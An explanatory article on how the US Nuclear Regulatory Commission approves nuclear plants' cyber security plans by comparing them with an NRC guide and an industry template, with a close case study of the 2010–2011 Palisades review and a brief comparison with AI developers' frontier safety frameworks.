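# How regulators accept an operator's safety plan by comparing it with a reference standard

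## What it means to accept a plan against a reference standard

Safety regulators can decide whether to approve an operator's written plan by comparing it with a reference standard, a published document that shows what an acceptable plan looks like. The operator, a company that runs a hazardous facility, uses the plan to describe how it will control a risk such as fire, theft of dangerous material or a cyberattack. The reference standard can be a model plan from an industry body (a template), a guide from the regulator, a technical standard or a code of practice. The regulator looks hardest at the points where the plan differs from the standard, called deviations, and the company must justify or remove each one.

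The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, reviewed nuclear plants' cyber security plans this way in 2010 and 2011. The NRC withheld passages it considered security-sensitive, but much of the paperwork is public, so an outsider can follow the method closely.

### Why a regulator asks for a plan

Where facilities are alike and the danger stays the same, a regulator can do well enough without plans by writing out every measure itself and sending inspectors to look for each one. This approach suits nuclear plants less well because they differ in age, layout and equipment, and because ways of attacking computers change faster than regulations do.

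The NRC's cyber security rule sets an outcome. A licensee (the company that holds the license to operate the plant) must provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are safe from attacks up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's official description of the adversary a plant must withstand. The licensee's plan must both describe how it will meet the requirements and account for site conditions that affect the work, according to the staff evaluation enclosed with Chawla's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2011), an approval letter to one Michigan plant. Only the licensee knows those conditions well. A written plan also gives the regulator something definite to hold the company to afterwards.

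The drawback of this arrangement is vagueness. Because "high assurance" is not a number, a licensee cannot tell from the rule alone when it has done enough, and two reviewers could disagree. A reference standard helps by giving an example of what the regulator will accept.

The NRC now wants to go further in the same direction. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would shift its physical security requirements from prescriptive rules to performance-based criteria, and it lists cyber security among the areas covered. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) described the prescriptive requirements to be replaced as decades old. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and security clearances, would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount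 rate. The proposal is not yet law, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave January 12, 2027 as the planned date of the final rule, as of September 1. If the NRC does take detail out of its rules, the plans and the standards behind them will probably have to include more of it.

### The layers from statute to practice

A plan sits near the bottom of a stack of documents. Lochbaum (2014), in *Hierarchy of Nuclear Regulatory Requirements*, a guide for activists from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US science advocacy group, puts acts of Congress at the top and the NRC's regulations beneath them. For cyber security at the Palisades plant in Michigan, which Entergy Nuclear Operations then ran, the full stack looked like this:

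| Layer | At Palisades | Who writes it | Does it bind the licensee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Congress | Yes |
| Rule | Section 73.54 in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations | NRC | Yes |
| Regulatory guide | Regulatory Guide 5.71 | NRC staff | No |
| Industry template | NEI 08-09, Revision 6 | Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association | No |
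| Plan | Palisades cyber security plan | Entergy | Yes, once the license refers to it |
| Procedures | The plant's own work instructions | Entergy | Indirectly, as the means of carrying out the plan |
| Practice | What staff do on an ordinary shift | Nobody | The other layers exist to shape it |

As the right-hand column shows, the rule and the plan are legally binding, but the regulatory guide and the template are not, even though a reviewer uses those two most. A regulatory guide describes methods that NRC staff consider acceptable, and the NRC prints a standard notice on its guides that "compliance with them is not required". A licensee may use another method if that method gives the agency a basis for the findings required for a license. The template has even less official standing because it is an industry document. It is usable because NRC staff endorsed it, meaning that they stated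 in writing that licensees could use it to prepare an acceptable plan.

In practice, operators usually have more reason to copy the reference standard than to depart from it. The NRC observes that using its guides saves staff time and simplifies approval, because the staff have already accepted the methods in them. Departing from the agency's expectations takes more work. NRC staff review reactor applications using a standard review plan, which is published and gives instructions and acceptance criteria for each part of an application. One of its chapters, *Other Seismic Category I Structures* (2013), opens with a notice that compliance is again optional, but the applicant must identify every difference from the criteria and evaluate how its alternative still meets the regulations. An operator with a good reason to differ can do that, but one without strong views will copy. A plan that follows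 the template word for word may therefore be better evidence of the work involved in deviating than of how hard the operator thought about its own plant.

A sentence that the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote as a suggestion becomes a legal obligation when a licensee copies it into a plan and the NRC approves the plan. The amendment to the Palisades license, for example, requires Entergy to "fully implement and maintain in effect all provisions" of the approved plan.

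When the NRC revises a guide, licensees whose license documents are based on the old version do not have to adopt the new one. Two plants that both match the guide may therefore be matching different versions of it.

A reviewer in Washington can compare the statute, rule, guide, template and plan from the documents alone. Inspectors have to check whether the plant's procedures reflect the plan and whether the night shift follows them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages* makes the same distinction between the review plans, guides and endorsements the NRC uses to state what it expects and the separate inspection procedures it uses to gauge whether owners comply.

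### Conformity, adequacy and implementation

Suppose a city requires every restaurant to have a hygiene plan. The restaurant association publishes a model plan, and the health department says it will accept plans that follow the model. Under the model plan, kitchen staff must keep the refrigerator at or below a set temperature, log the reading twice a day, and cut raw chicken on a separate board.

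A plan conforms to a reference standard when it matches the standard. For example, if a new restaurant copies the model plan and changes only the name at the top, an official who compares the two documents will find no other differences.

A plan is adequate if carrying it out would control the risk, and a plan can match the reference standard perfectly without being adequate. For example, a restaurant that serves raw oysters might submit a plan that matches a model written for ordinary kitchens. The model doesn't cover shellfish, so a customer could fall ill even if every cook followed the plan exactly.

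Now the owner adds two good pages on shellfish, which makes the plan adequate. Then the thermometer breaks, and a cook fills in the log from memory for the next three weeks. This is a failure of implementation, because people aren't doing what the plan says.

A plan can also differ from the standard and still be safe. A chef who cooks in sealed bags at temperatures the standard doesn't mention will have a plan with many deviations, but her food may be safer than her neighbour's. A mismatch is therefore only a reason to look closer. Similarly, staff can follow a plan perfectly even when the plan itself is bad.

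Each of these questions needs different evidence. A reviewer can check conformity in an afternoon by comparing the plan with the reference standard. Judging adequacy requires knowledge of the hazard and the particular site. Checking implementation requires repeated visits, because a kitchen that followed its plan in March may have stopped by June.

Conformity can still be good evidence of adequacy if the standard itself would control the risk and the facility resembles those the standard was written for. The staff evaluation for Palisades contains an argument of this kind. According to the evaluation, the security controls in the NRC's guide come from publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards laboratory, and those publications are based on "well-understood cyber threats, risks, and vulnerabilities" and equally well-understood countermeasures.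 So a plan that adopts the controls should protect the plant. That inference is reasonable, but it depends mostly on a claim about the standard, which the reviewer of any one plan accepts as given. If the threats turn out to be less well understood than the evaluation assumes, every plan that matches the guide will have the same weakness.

All three questions appear in the Palisades papers, but the support for each is very different. In the cover letter, Chawla called the change "generally consistent with" the industry template, a statement about conformity that the staff could check directly. In the license amendment, the NRC found "reasonable assurance" that the licensee can carry out the authorized activities without endangering the public, which is a judgement of adequacy. The NRC also found reasonable assurance that the activities will comply with its regulations. For implementation,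 that finding could only be a forecast, because much of the work was still to be done and the same amendment approved a schedule of future milestones leading up to full implementation.

### Two meanings of "acceptance"

In NRC documents, "acceptance" can mean either a decision that an application contains enough information to review or approval of what the application proposes. The two decisions can come years apart.

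The agency makes the early decision in what it calls an acceptance review. Its instruction for new reactors, the NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014), gives staff 60 days to check that an application is complete and has enough technical depth. They start the detailed review only after that, with a baseline schedule of 30 months for a combined license (permission to build and operate a reactor) and 42 months for certification of a reactor design. The 2014 revision slightly raised the requirement, from enough information to "begin" the review to enough to "conduct" it. Staff do compare the application with guidance and checklists at this stage, which adds to the confusion, but they are checking whether the required material is there and don't judge whether it is right until later.

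The spent-fuel division's draft instruction of February 2009, the NRC's *Acceptance Review Process*, states more bluntly that the check does not determine whether the applicant's methods are technically correct or its results accurate, and that the detailed review may still uncover flaws serious enough for a denial. The division planned to use the share of applications it denied after full review as a measure of how well its acceptance reviews worked. Acceptance review also applies to the kind of plan discussed here, since the reactor office's draft procedure, the NRC's *Acceptance Review Procedures*, lists changes to security plans among the requests it covers.

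Palisades illustrates both meanings. A letter of July 2011 approved its cyber security plan, a year after Entergy applied. In December 2013 Entergy asked to change the date for full implementation. Chawla's *LIC-109 Acceptance of Palisades Cyber Security Plan Implementation Schedule* (2014), an e-mail sent the following February, accepts the request as detailed enough for the staff to proceed with their technical review. It does not approve the change.

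A statement that a regulator has "accepted" a plan can easily be mistaken for an approval. In March 2024, the uranium enrichment company Urenco USA (2024) published a notice with a headline beginning "NRC Accepts", about its request to raise enrichment levels from 5.5% to 10%. According to the notice, the NRC had agreed to review the request and expected to decide by the end of the year. "Approval" is the safer word for that later decision. When a document reports only that a regulator "accepted" a plan, it is worth checking whether the regulator approved the plan or only agreed to review it.

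### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers now publish roughly similar plans, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models. Most frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. They also describe the tests that show whether a model is near a threshold, security against theft of the model, restrictions on its use and, in many cases, conditions for halting work. The first framework appeared in September 2023. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one; four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models,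 counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. Recent laws also refer to these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, wording that treats having a plan and carrying it out as separate duties.

A nuclear plant's cyber security plan and an AI developer's framework have little in common as engineering, but outsiders who rely on either one need to know what it means to say that the plan agrees with a standard. At minimum, it means that the two documents resemble each other. How much more it means depends on where the standard came from, what the reviewer did about deviations from it, and whether anyone later checked that the operator was following the plan.

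## How an industry template becomes the standard a reviewer uses

By the end of 2010, NRC staff reviewing a nuclear plant's cyber security plan could compare it with their own agency's guide or with a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. They also had instructions for making the comparison. All three documents were less than a year old, and the rule behind them dated only from March 2009.

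### The rule, and the guidance that came before it

Section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations applies to the computers and networks that a plant uses for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to support systems whose compromise would harm any of those functions. A licensee must provide "high assurance" that these systems are "adequately protected" from attacks that would corrupt or expose data, shut users out or disrupt operations. The rule does not define how much protection is adequate or how sure the licensee must be. The design basis threat specifies the strength of the attacker, but the NRC withholds part of it from the public.

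The rule is more specific about the plan itself, which must explain how the licensee will detect attacks in time, limit the damage, correct the weakness that the attacker used and restore the affected systems. But the rule does not set a password length or list the networks that a plant must keep apart, so a licensee has to get that kind of detail elsewhere.

The industry had been writing such detail for years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered plants to address certain cyber weaknesses, and in 2004 it published a method for plants to assess themselves. NEI used the method to write a guide, NEI 04-04, which the NRC accepted in December 2005 as a way to run a cyber security programme. Licensees then agreed to have programmes that followed the guide in place by 2008, according to the NRC staff report *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls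 Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

That acceptance did not carry over to the new rule. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5061* (2018), a proposed update that shows the 2010 wording beside the changes, describes the accepted programme as interim and notes that the agency had not yet proposed comprehensive cyber regulations in 2005. An endorsement covers a particular requirement, so the industry may have to start again when that requirement changes.

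By then the agency's guidance and the industry's had become hard to separate. NRC staff drew on NEI 04-04 when they added cyber security to a 2006 guide on computers in safety systems. Lee and colleagues report that this material later went into the NRC's main cyber security guide, so some of the standard the NRC now uses draws on industry guidance.

### Two model plans

The main guide, Regulatory Guide 5.71, came out in January 2010. One appendix contains a model plan, and two others contain the security controls that the plan refers to. A control is a particular safeguard, such as locking an account after several failed logins. The staff took their approach from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for the federal government's information systems.

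NEI had submitted its own template to the NRC four months earlier, in September 2009. The staff responded with at least 35 draft requests for additional information (RAIs), formal questions they would normally put to a single applicant. In March 2010, *Industry Responses to NRC Draft RAIs 7, 8 and 35* (Roe, 2010) answered three that an earlier reply had left open, and in April, *Industry Supplemental Responses to NRC Draft RAIs on NEI 08-09* (Roe, 2010) provided further answers.

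One small change was to the template's worked example, a plant network with four levels, of which level 4 has the most protection. A barrier such as a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, separates level 3 from level 2. *Responses*, an industry paper answering the NRC's questions, put some of the plant's security equipment in level 2, on the less protected side of the barrier. The version that NEI published in April puts all of it in levels 3 and 4. The example is hypothetical, but NEI offered it to show licensees what a sufficient description looks like, and some of them would presumably have copied it.

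That April version was Revision 6 of NEI 08-09, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010). A licensee fills in the passages in square brackets, such as the site name, job titles and some review intervals. It also describes its own network defences, stating which levels hold the safety and security equipment, what rules govern data passing between levels, and how the plant enforces those rules. Under the instructions, changes to the rest of the text "should be avoided".

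Most of a finished plan is therefore NEI's text. The plan contains much less about the plant than one might expect, because it commits the licensee to a procedure for choosing controls. For each critical digital asset (a device or network that performs, supports, protects or gives a path to one of the protected functions), a team at the plant goes through the controls in the template's appendices. The team can apply a control as written, or use an alternative if it documents an analysis confirming that the alternative protects the asset at least as well. It can also omit a control if it shows that the attack route the control would block doesn't exist for that asset.

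The records of those decisions stay at the plant, where inspectors can ask for them. Two plants could submit identical plans and end up with quite different protections.

The NRC's model plan and NEI's cover much the same ground, with some differences:

| | Regulatory Guide 5.71 | NEI 08-09, Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2010 | April 2010 |
| Written by | NRC staff | Employees of twelve power companies and NEI, with NRC input |
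| Source of the controls | NIST 800-53, Revision 3 | NIST 800-53, Revision 2, and a 2008 draft NIST guide to industrial control systems |
| How often the licensee confirms that controls are still in place | Every year, or more often if a control requires it | Every 24 months (in brackets, so a site can change it), or more often if a control requires it |

NEI's template also treats a periodic control as on time if the licensee performs it within 1.25 times the stated interval, so a review of user accounts due every 31 days would still be on time on day 38. NEI adds that licensees should not use this extension repeatedly for convenience.

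### The definition of "cyber attack"

In May 2010 the NRC wrote to NEI that licensees could use Revision 6, except for its definition of "cyber attack", to prepare their plans. A second letter in June settled the definition.

NEI had defined a cyber attack as an event in which there was reason to believe that an adversary had carried out, attempted or credibly threatened "malicious exploitation of a SSEP function" (safety, security and emergency preparedness). The agreed wording is almost the same, but ends with "malicious exploitation of a CDA" (critical digital asset).

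Suppose an intruder takes over a network switch that leads to a safety system, and the plant's staff catch him before he goes further. This is clearly an attack under the replacement definition, because he has exploited a digital asset. A licensee using NEI's definition could have concluded that there had been no attack, since it is debatable whether he exploited a safety function or even tried to. The difference probably mattered most for reporting, because a licensee with an NEI-based plan has to report cyber attacks to the NRC, and a narrower definition would mean fewer reports.

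This was a partial endorsement, and the NRC has given others. In July 2012 it accepted NEI 10-04, a companion guide to identifying the systems that the rule covers, except for two sections. In another case, NEI wrote a paper proposing changes to plants' programmes, and the NRC replied with a letter that it described as "not an endorsement". Licensees could still make the changes, but they had to ensure for themselves that the changes did not make their plans less effective.

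### What the reviewer's instructions contain

The NRC's instructions to its own reviewers came last. In a notice dated May 26, *Proposed NUREG-0800; Standard Review Plan Section 13.6.6* (2010), staff invited comments on a draft, and they issued the final text in November. Entergy had applied in July for approval of its Palisades plan, so the agency received at least one plan before the instructions were final.

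The finished section, the NRC's *Cyber Security Plan* (2010), lists 23 areas of review and ties each to a part of the rule. The first ten cover how the licensee sets up its programme: its purpose, policies and training, how it identifies and tests critical assets, its layers of defence and its controls. Four cover monitoring, such as vulnerability scans. Seven deal with change, because replacing a controller or installing new software can make a secure plant insecure. The last two are periodic review of the whole programme and record keeping.

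Under the main test, a plan is "considered acceptable if it agrees with the plan template" in Regulatory Guide 5.71, with the latest version of NEI 08-09 that the NRC has approved, or with any other guidelines the NRC has approved. This test gives NEI 08-09, the industry's template, its practical force, because a reviewer who finds that a plan agrees with it has a published reason to approve the plan.

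Most of the remaining pages are checklists. Each row of the main checklist gives a section of the model plan, the requirement behind it and the acceptance criteria, followed by three empty columns headed "Accept", "Accept with RAI" (request for additional information) and "Reject". The middle column is for a passage that is acceptable if the licensee answers a question about it.

In the row on identifying critical assets, for example, the reviewer checks that the plan describes a way to find every system whose failure could affect safety, security or emergency preparedness, without giving credit for existing protections. The plan must also describe how the licensee will trace the other equipment those systems depend on. The reviewer can check all of this by reading the plan, but the checklist has no column for whether the licensee's team would actually find the equipment.

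The criteria are worded inconsistently, perhaps because the staff were turning optional guidance into something they could mark. One row on the plant's cyber security team (CST) reads "It is recommended that the CST must have broad knowledge". This mixes a recommendation with a requirement, so it is unclear how a reviewer should treat a plan that ignores it.

A bigger difficulty is that the checklist's rows follow the NRC's model plan. A licensee that copies NEI's template will typically promise to check its controls every 24 months, but the matching row requires a check every year. Presumably the plan still passes, since agreement with either template is enough. But then the reviewer cannot judge the plan by the checklist alone and has to know where the two templates differ.

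The NRC also limits the review by making it "programmatic". Staff confirm that the licensee has a process for choosing and maintaining its defences, but they do not review any design information in the plan and leave the defences themselves to inspectors. The NRC's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Security*, which appears to be an earlier version of the instructions, used the example in NEI 04-04 to show how much detail an applicant should give about its defences. It also listed the results of the applicant's first cyber assessment among the material for review, but those results are not among the 23 areas listed in 2010.

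The instructions end with a model finding, and a reviewer who is satisfied should write something "substantially equivalent" to it. In the model finding, staff state that they reviewed the plan "for format and content" using the NRC's template and found all the features they consider essential. They also state that the plan complies with the Commission's regulations, including section 73.54, which requires high assurance. A check of format and content supports the conclusion that the plan complies only if the template itself is good enough to satisfy the rule.

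### The duty to declare differences

Section 50.34(h) of the NRC's regulations requires an applicant to identify and justify its departures from a review plan in design features, analytical techniques and procedural measures. The NRC repeats this requirement in a footnote to its criteria for cyber security plans and applies it to both applicants and licensees.

Because one of those criteria is agreement with an approved template, a licensee may have to declare a departure from the template. Under NEI's text, for instance, a plant commits to keeping audit records from its critical assets for at least 12 months, and the period is not in brackets. A licensee that wanted to keep them for only six months would have to point out the change and explain why that was enough.

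The licensee's duty to list where its plan differs from the template makes a quick review possible, because the reviewer can start from that list instead of searching a long plan for every altered word and guessing at the reason. A careful reviewer will still compare the documents, since the licensee could miss a difference or leave one out.

### A refusal in 2017

When the industry wrote NEI's template, it expected each plant to have "small handfuls" of digital assets to assess, according to NEI (2014). Plants found many hundreds, and in some cases thousands. Going through every control for every asset was a huge job, so NEI wrote another guide, NEI 13-10, to help plants sort and assess their assets. The NRC found the first version acceptable in February 2014.

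In February 2017 NEI asked the NRC to endorse Revision 5 of that guide, which included lessons from a workshop the year before. NRC staff replied in *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, “Cyber Security Control Assessments,” Revision 5* (2017) that they could not accept it yet, mainly because NEI had replaced "safety" with "safety-related".

In nuclear regulation, "safety-related" is the narrower of the two terms, and plants also rely on equipment it does not cover. The staff explained that some of this equipment has to keep working during accidents that a particular chapter of the plant's safety report does not analyse. With the new term, plants would no longer have classed that equipment as "direct" critical assets, even though an attack on it could significantly affect safety.

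The NRC told NEI to restore the old word and add a paragraph listing the functions it covers, such as the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down. The NRC enclosed a marked-up copy with the corrections. NEI (2020) dates the NRC's acceptance of the next version to September 7, 2017, about seven weeks after the refusal.

### Should the industry write the test?

Templates save time for both the regulator and applicants. The NRC put its 35 or more questions to NEI once instead of to every applicant. After it endorsed the text, its reviewers could concentrate on the bracketed passages and the differences applicants declared. Templates also help reviewers treat licensees equally, because a reviewer who has accepted a sentence in one plan would find it hard to reject the same sentence in the next. According to *What is NEI 08-09?*, an article by the security software company Tripwire,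 the industry wrote the template partly to make implementation uniform.

The template also helps weaker operators. A company with one plant and a small security staff gets the work of specialists from Exelon, Duke and ten other power companies. When a problem turns up at several sites, NEI can correct a single document, as it did in an addendum after the 2016 workshops.

But a template spreads its mistakes along with its lessons. The guess about "small handfuls" of assets was a mistake about workload, so it took up plants' time but did not necessarily leave them exposed to attack. A mistake about how attackers behave could have been more dangerous.

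The more familiar worry is that companies that have to pay for security have a reason to prefer narrow definitions and long intervals between checks. All 22 people whom NEI credits as contributors worked for NEI or for power companies, and one of them worked for Entergy, which then used the template at Palisades. Where NEI's wording differed from the NRC's, it tended to mean less work for licensees: a definition under which fewer events would count as attacks, a check every two years instead of every year, and later a term that would have moved equipment out of the most important category. All three examples fit that motive, but they are not a fair sample, since two of them are known because the NRC objected to them.

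The record supports fairly well the usual reply that the industry only drafts the test and the regulator decides whether to use it. NRC staff questioned the template before endorsing it, rejected one definition, and in 2017 noticed the effect a single changed term would have. They had also published their own model plan three months before NEI's final version, so they had an alternative if the template was poor. The rule also binds a licensee whatever the template contains.

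The reply is weaker on who else had a say. NEI's first submission carried markings that restricted it to official use, and NEI removed them only in January 2010, in a revision otherwise "virtually identical" to the one from September. The NRC endorsed the template four months later. It asked for public comment on its review instructions only in the month of the endorsement, when the text that most licensees would copy was nearly settled. So the main check on the industry's draft was the skill of a few NRC staff. They were evidently good at spotting a loose definition, but it is harder to know whether they, or anyone reading a template at a desk, could have spotted a wrong assumption about what plants would find when they started counting their equipment.

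### The standard since 2010

The NRC issued Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 5.71 in February 2023. In the 2018 draft, NRC staff wrote that they were revising the guide to reflect lessons from inspections, cyberattacks, new technology, a newer edition of the NIST catalogue and a 2015 rule on reporting cyber events. They also had to account for an October 2010 decision in which the Commission extended its cyber rule to plant equipment outside the reactor systems that can affect radiological safety. Licensees had already changed their plans to include this equipment.

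NEI's template has changed less. In May 2024 Lee and colleagues still described Revision 6, from April 2010, as the template that licensees use, and said that NEI 08-09 is generally "synonymous" with the term "cybersecurity plan". Additions and companion guides have changed how plants apply the template, but its controls came from an edition of the NIST catalogue one older than the edition behind the NRC's own 2010 guide.

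The 2010 review instructions refer to Regulatory Guide 5.71 without a revision number and to the most recent approved version of NEI 08-09. Read literally, they would let a new applicant choose between a model from 2023 and one from 2010, and a reviewer could accept a plan that agrees with either.

The NRC's June 2026 proposal to make its security rules more performance-based could put the status of both documents in doubt. The staff endorsed NEI 08-09 as a way to meet the current section 73.54. If the final rule changes that section substantially, the NRC will have to decide whether the endorsement still holds. When it faced a similar decision about NEI 04-04 in 2009, the industry had to write a new template.

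## A section-by-section review: the Palisades cyber security plan, 2010–2011

Entergy applied for approval of its Palisades cyber security plan on July 26, 2010, and the NRC approved it on July 28, 2011. The 17-page staff evaluation that Chawla enclosed with the approval consists mostly of topic-by-topic findings that the plan matches the standard. It also describes several places where Entergy's text differed, and those passages show much more clearly how closely the staff read the plan.

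### A year of letters

Entergy's July application was its second. In a March 2011 letter asking the company for more information, Chawla called it "resubmitted". Entergy's *License Amendment Request*, a letter about its Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana, suggests why Entergy applied twice. Entergy had filed a request for Waterford in November 2009, before the NRC endorsed NEI's template. After the NRC wrote to it in May 2010, Entergy withdrew that request and filed another, citing the NRC's June 2010 letter on the template. Entergy probably did the same for Palisades. If so, when it wrote the version that the NRC staff reviewed, it already knew what text they would accept.

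Entergy sent further information in September and November 2010. Between those two letters the Commission, which heads the NRC, widened its reading of the cyber security rule. Entergy answered the staff's questions about the plan on February 15, 2011. On April 4 it sent a supplement on three remaining matters: which systems the plan covers, how long the company keeps records, and when it will finish the work. By then it had put every change into a clean copy of the plan, called Revision 0.

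A clean copy is easier to inspect against, but it doesn't show what Entergy first proposed. An outsider relies mostly on the staff evaluation to learn that.

### The pattern of the review

The technical part of the evaluation has 23 numbered sections. The first 21 cover the content of the plan, and the last two cover the schedule and the wording of the license.

The section on tabletop reviews and validation testing is typical. In this work, the plant's team traces how each critical digital asset connects to other equipment. The staff first summarise the plan, which says the team will confirm each asset's direct and indirect connections, either electronically or by walking through the plant. They then name the matching passages in NEI's template (section 3.1.5) and the NRC's guide (Regulatory Position C.3.1.4). They report that Entergy's text is comparable to the guide "without deviation"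 and conclude that the plan "adequately describes tabletop reviews and validation testing".

The staff treat most other topics the same way. In each of these examples they found no deviation and concluded that the plan "adequately describes" the matter:

| Topic | What the plan describes | Template section | Matching part of the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying critical digital assets | The licensee will document each asset's function and the consequences if an attacker compromised it | 3.1.3 | Position C.3.1.3 |
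| Responding to attacks | Policies, training, drills, and steps from detection to recovery | 4.6 | Appendix C, section C.8 |
| Training | Awareness, technical and specialised training, depending on a person's duties | 4.8 | Position C.3.3.2.8 |
| Managing risk | Programmes for tracking threats, learning from operating experience and correcting problems | 4.9 | Position C.4 and Appendix C, section C.13 |
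| Reviewing the programme | Procedures for reviewing its various parts | 4.12 | Position C.4.3 and Appendix A, section A.4.3 |

Of the 21 sections on content, 18 include a finding of no deviation. Two of the other three contain departures that the staff discuss at length. In the third, on applying security controls, the staff raise no concern. Seventeen of the 21 sections end with the words "adequately describes", and the other four use "establishes", "established" or "addresses".

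Entergy wrote its plan from NEI's template, but the staff state that they reviewed it against the NRC's guide. They call the two "comparable documents" that share "essentially the same general approach" and the same set of controls. The two still differ in some ways. For example, NEI's interval for confirming that controls are still in place is 24 months, while the guide's is one year. The staff found Palisades' monitoring arrangements comparable to the guide without deviation, and did not mention an interval. The evaluation doesn't show whether Entergy chose 12 months, declared the difference elsewhere, or used the longer interval without the staff counting it as a deviation.

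### What differed at Palisades

Near the end of the evaluation the staff list seven differences between Entergy's submission and the template. Two of them concern the same term, which leaves six separate departures:

| Departure | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Emergency planning" instead of "emergency preparedness" | Wording | Entergy corrected it after a question |
| "Hardware VPN" as a way to isolate equipment | Substance | Entergy withdrew it after a question |
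| "Safety monitoring" systems in level 3 of the network | Accepted difference | The staff agreed, and it stayed |
| Plant systems outside the reactor systems | Changed interpretation of the rule | Entergy added them to the plan |
| How long to keep records | Error in the template | Entergy adopted replacement text that NEI had drafted |
| Dates for carrying out the plan | Newer industry template | Entergy filed a revised schedule |

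Only the first three came from Entergy itself. The other three came from decisions by the Commission, the staff and NEI after Entergy applied, so they are evidence more about the standard than about the company.

The staff call all of these deviations "acceptable", including the ones Entergy had removed. Someone who read only the list could easily conclude that the NRC had approved the hardware VPN, which isn't in the approved plan.

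### Emergency preparedness at Palisades and Seabrook

The rule protects computer systems that serve "emergency preparedness functions, including offsite communications". Entergy wrote "emergency planning" functions in its statement of scope and "emergency plan functions" in its description of the network's levels. The staff replied that the rule doesn't address "emergency planning" functions, and asked what Entergy's term covered and how the plan would protect the systems the rule mentions. Entergy restored the rule's term in both places.

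Entergy's term may just be loose writing, but a plant's team could take "emergency plan functions" to mean only the functions listed in the emergency plan document. If the plant used a computer only for emergency drills, the team's decision about whether to protect it could then depend on whether it followed Entergy's term or the rule's.

NextEra, the operator of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, made a similar change to the same template, with more obvious consequences. It added what it called a clarification, which "narrowed the scope" of the emergency preparedness systems that the plan would cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Seabrook Station, Unit No. 1* (2011). After discussing the clarification with NRC staff, NextEra withdrew it on June 23, 2011, two months before the NRC approved the plan.

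After NextEra withdrew the clarification, it had no deviation to justify. The staff wrote that they had found none in the plan's scope, and mentioned the original difference only "for completeness of record". That note is clearer than the Palisades list because it states that the difference no longer exists. But the staff do not explain which systems NextEra had wanted to leave out, or why. When a licensee withdraws a departure, it usually remains unclear whether the licensee had a good argument for it.

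NextEra also ran Point Beach in Wisconsin and Duane Arnold in Iowa, and had included a clarification about emergency preparedness in both applications. It withdrew them on June 29 and June 22, respectively, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Point Beach Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2011) and *Duane Arnold Energy Center* (2011). The three withdrawals within eight days look like a single company decision, so they shouldn't count as three separate concessions by licensees.

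### The hardware VPN

Entergy's plan divided the plant's network into levels and limited the data that could pass from a less protected level to a more protected one. It listed several ways to do this, including firewalls, intrusion detection systems, air gaps (leaving equipment unconnected) and "deterministic one-way isolation devices". It gave data diodes and hardware virtual private networks (VPNs) as examples of one-way devices.

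A data diode's hardware has no path for data to travel back. A VPN is an encrypted connection across another network, and it normally carries traffic in both directions. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic, but an intruder who steals a password or finds a flaw in the VPN device may be able to send commands through the connection.

Entergy had proposed a hardware VPN as equal to the other deterministic methods. The staff wrote that, as they understood it, a hardware VPN has some extra security features but is open to intrusion in much the same way as VPN software. They asked Entergy to explain the hardware VPN's features and effectiveness. In later discussions, Entergy said it would remove the option, and the final plan left it out.

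This is the best evidence in the evaluation that comparison with a standard can catch a weakness in a plant's defences. If the plan had kept the hardware VPN option, Entergy could have used one where the template expects something like a data diode and still followed an approved plan. A reviewer who only checked that the plan had a section on network defences would have missed the problem, because seeing it required knowing how a hardware VPN works.

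The staff didn't have to decide whether a hardware VPN could be good enough, because Entergy dropped the request. The result gives other licensees reason to expect questions about the device, but it isn't a technical finding that they could apply to a different product.

At Seabrook, the NRC staff accepted a firewall with intrusion detection or prevention between levels 2 and 3, although a firewall is also less absolute than a data diode. NextEra's plan put a deterministic device between levels 3 and 4. The staff said they accepted the firewall because NextEra had committed to following the template's controls for non-deterministic barriers. The NRC therefore did not require one-way hardware at every boundary. Entergy's difficulty was probably that it had described a two-way technology as if it gave one-way protection.

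### Safety monitoring

Entergy also wrote that systems performing "safety monitoring" would be in level 3. The template's example reserves level 4 for the most protected equipment, so some systems with a role in safety would be one level lower.

The staff accepted this in two sentences, reasoning that "safety monitoring" adequately describes what data acquisition systems typically do, so these systems don't have to be in level 4. A data acquisition system collects readings from instruments. The staff presumably assumed, without saying so, that a system that only collects readings can't open a valve or stop a pump, so an attacker would gain less by controlling it.

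That argument is plausible, but it is about a category of equipment, not Palisades in particular. An operator who relies on a display during an accident could do the wrong thing if the reading is false. How serious that danger is at Palisades depends on which systems Entergy placed in level 3 and what other readings its operators have. The staff do not discuss either point in the published evaluation. They may not have known these details, because their instructions left it to inspectors to check a plant's actual defences.

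It is still the only one of Entergy's own three departures to survive. Entergy gave up the other two when the staff questioned them, and NextEra did the same with its clarification. No licensee in these cases is recorded as having successfully defended a disputed departure. This fits the idea that differing from a template is harder than copying it, though four plants run by two companies are a small sample.

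### A rule reinterpreted

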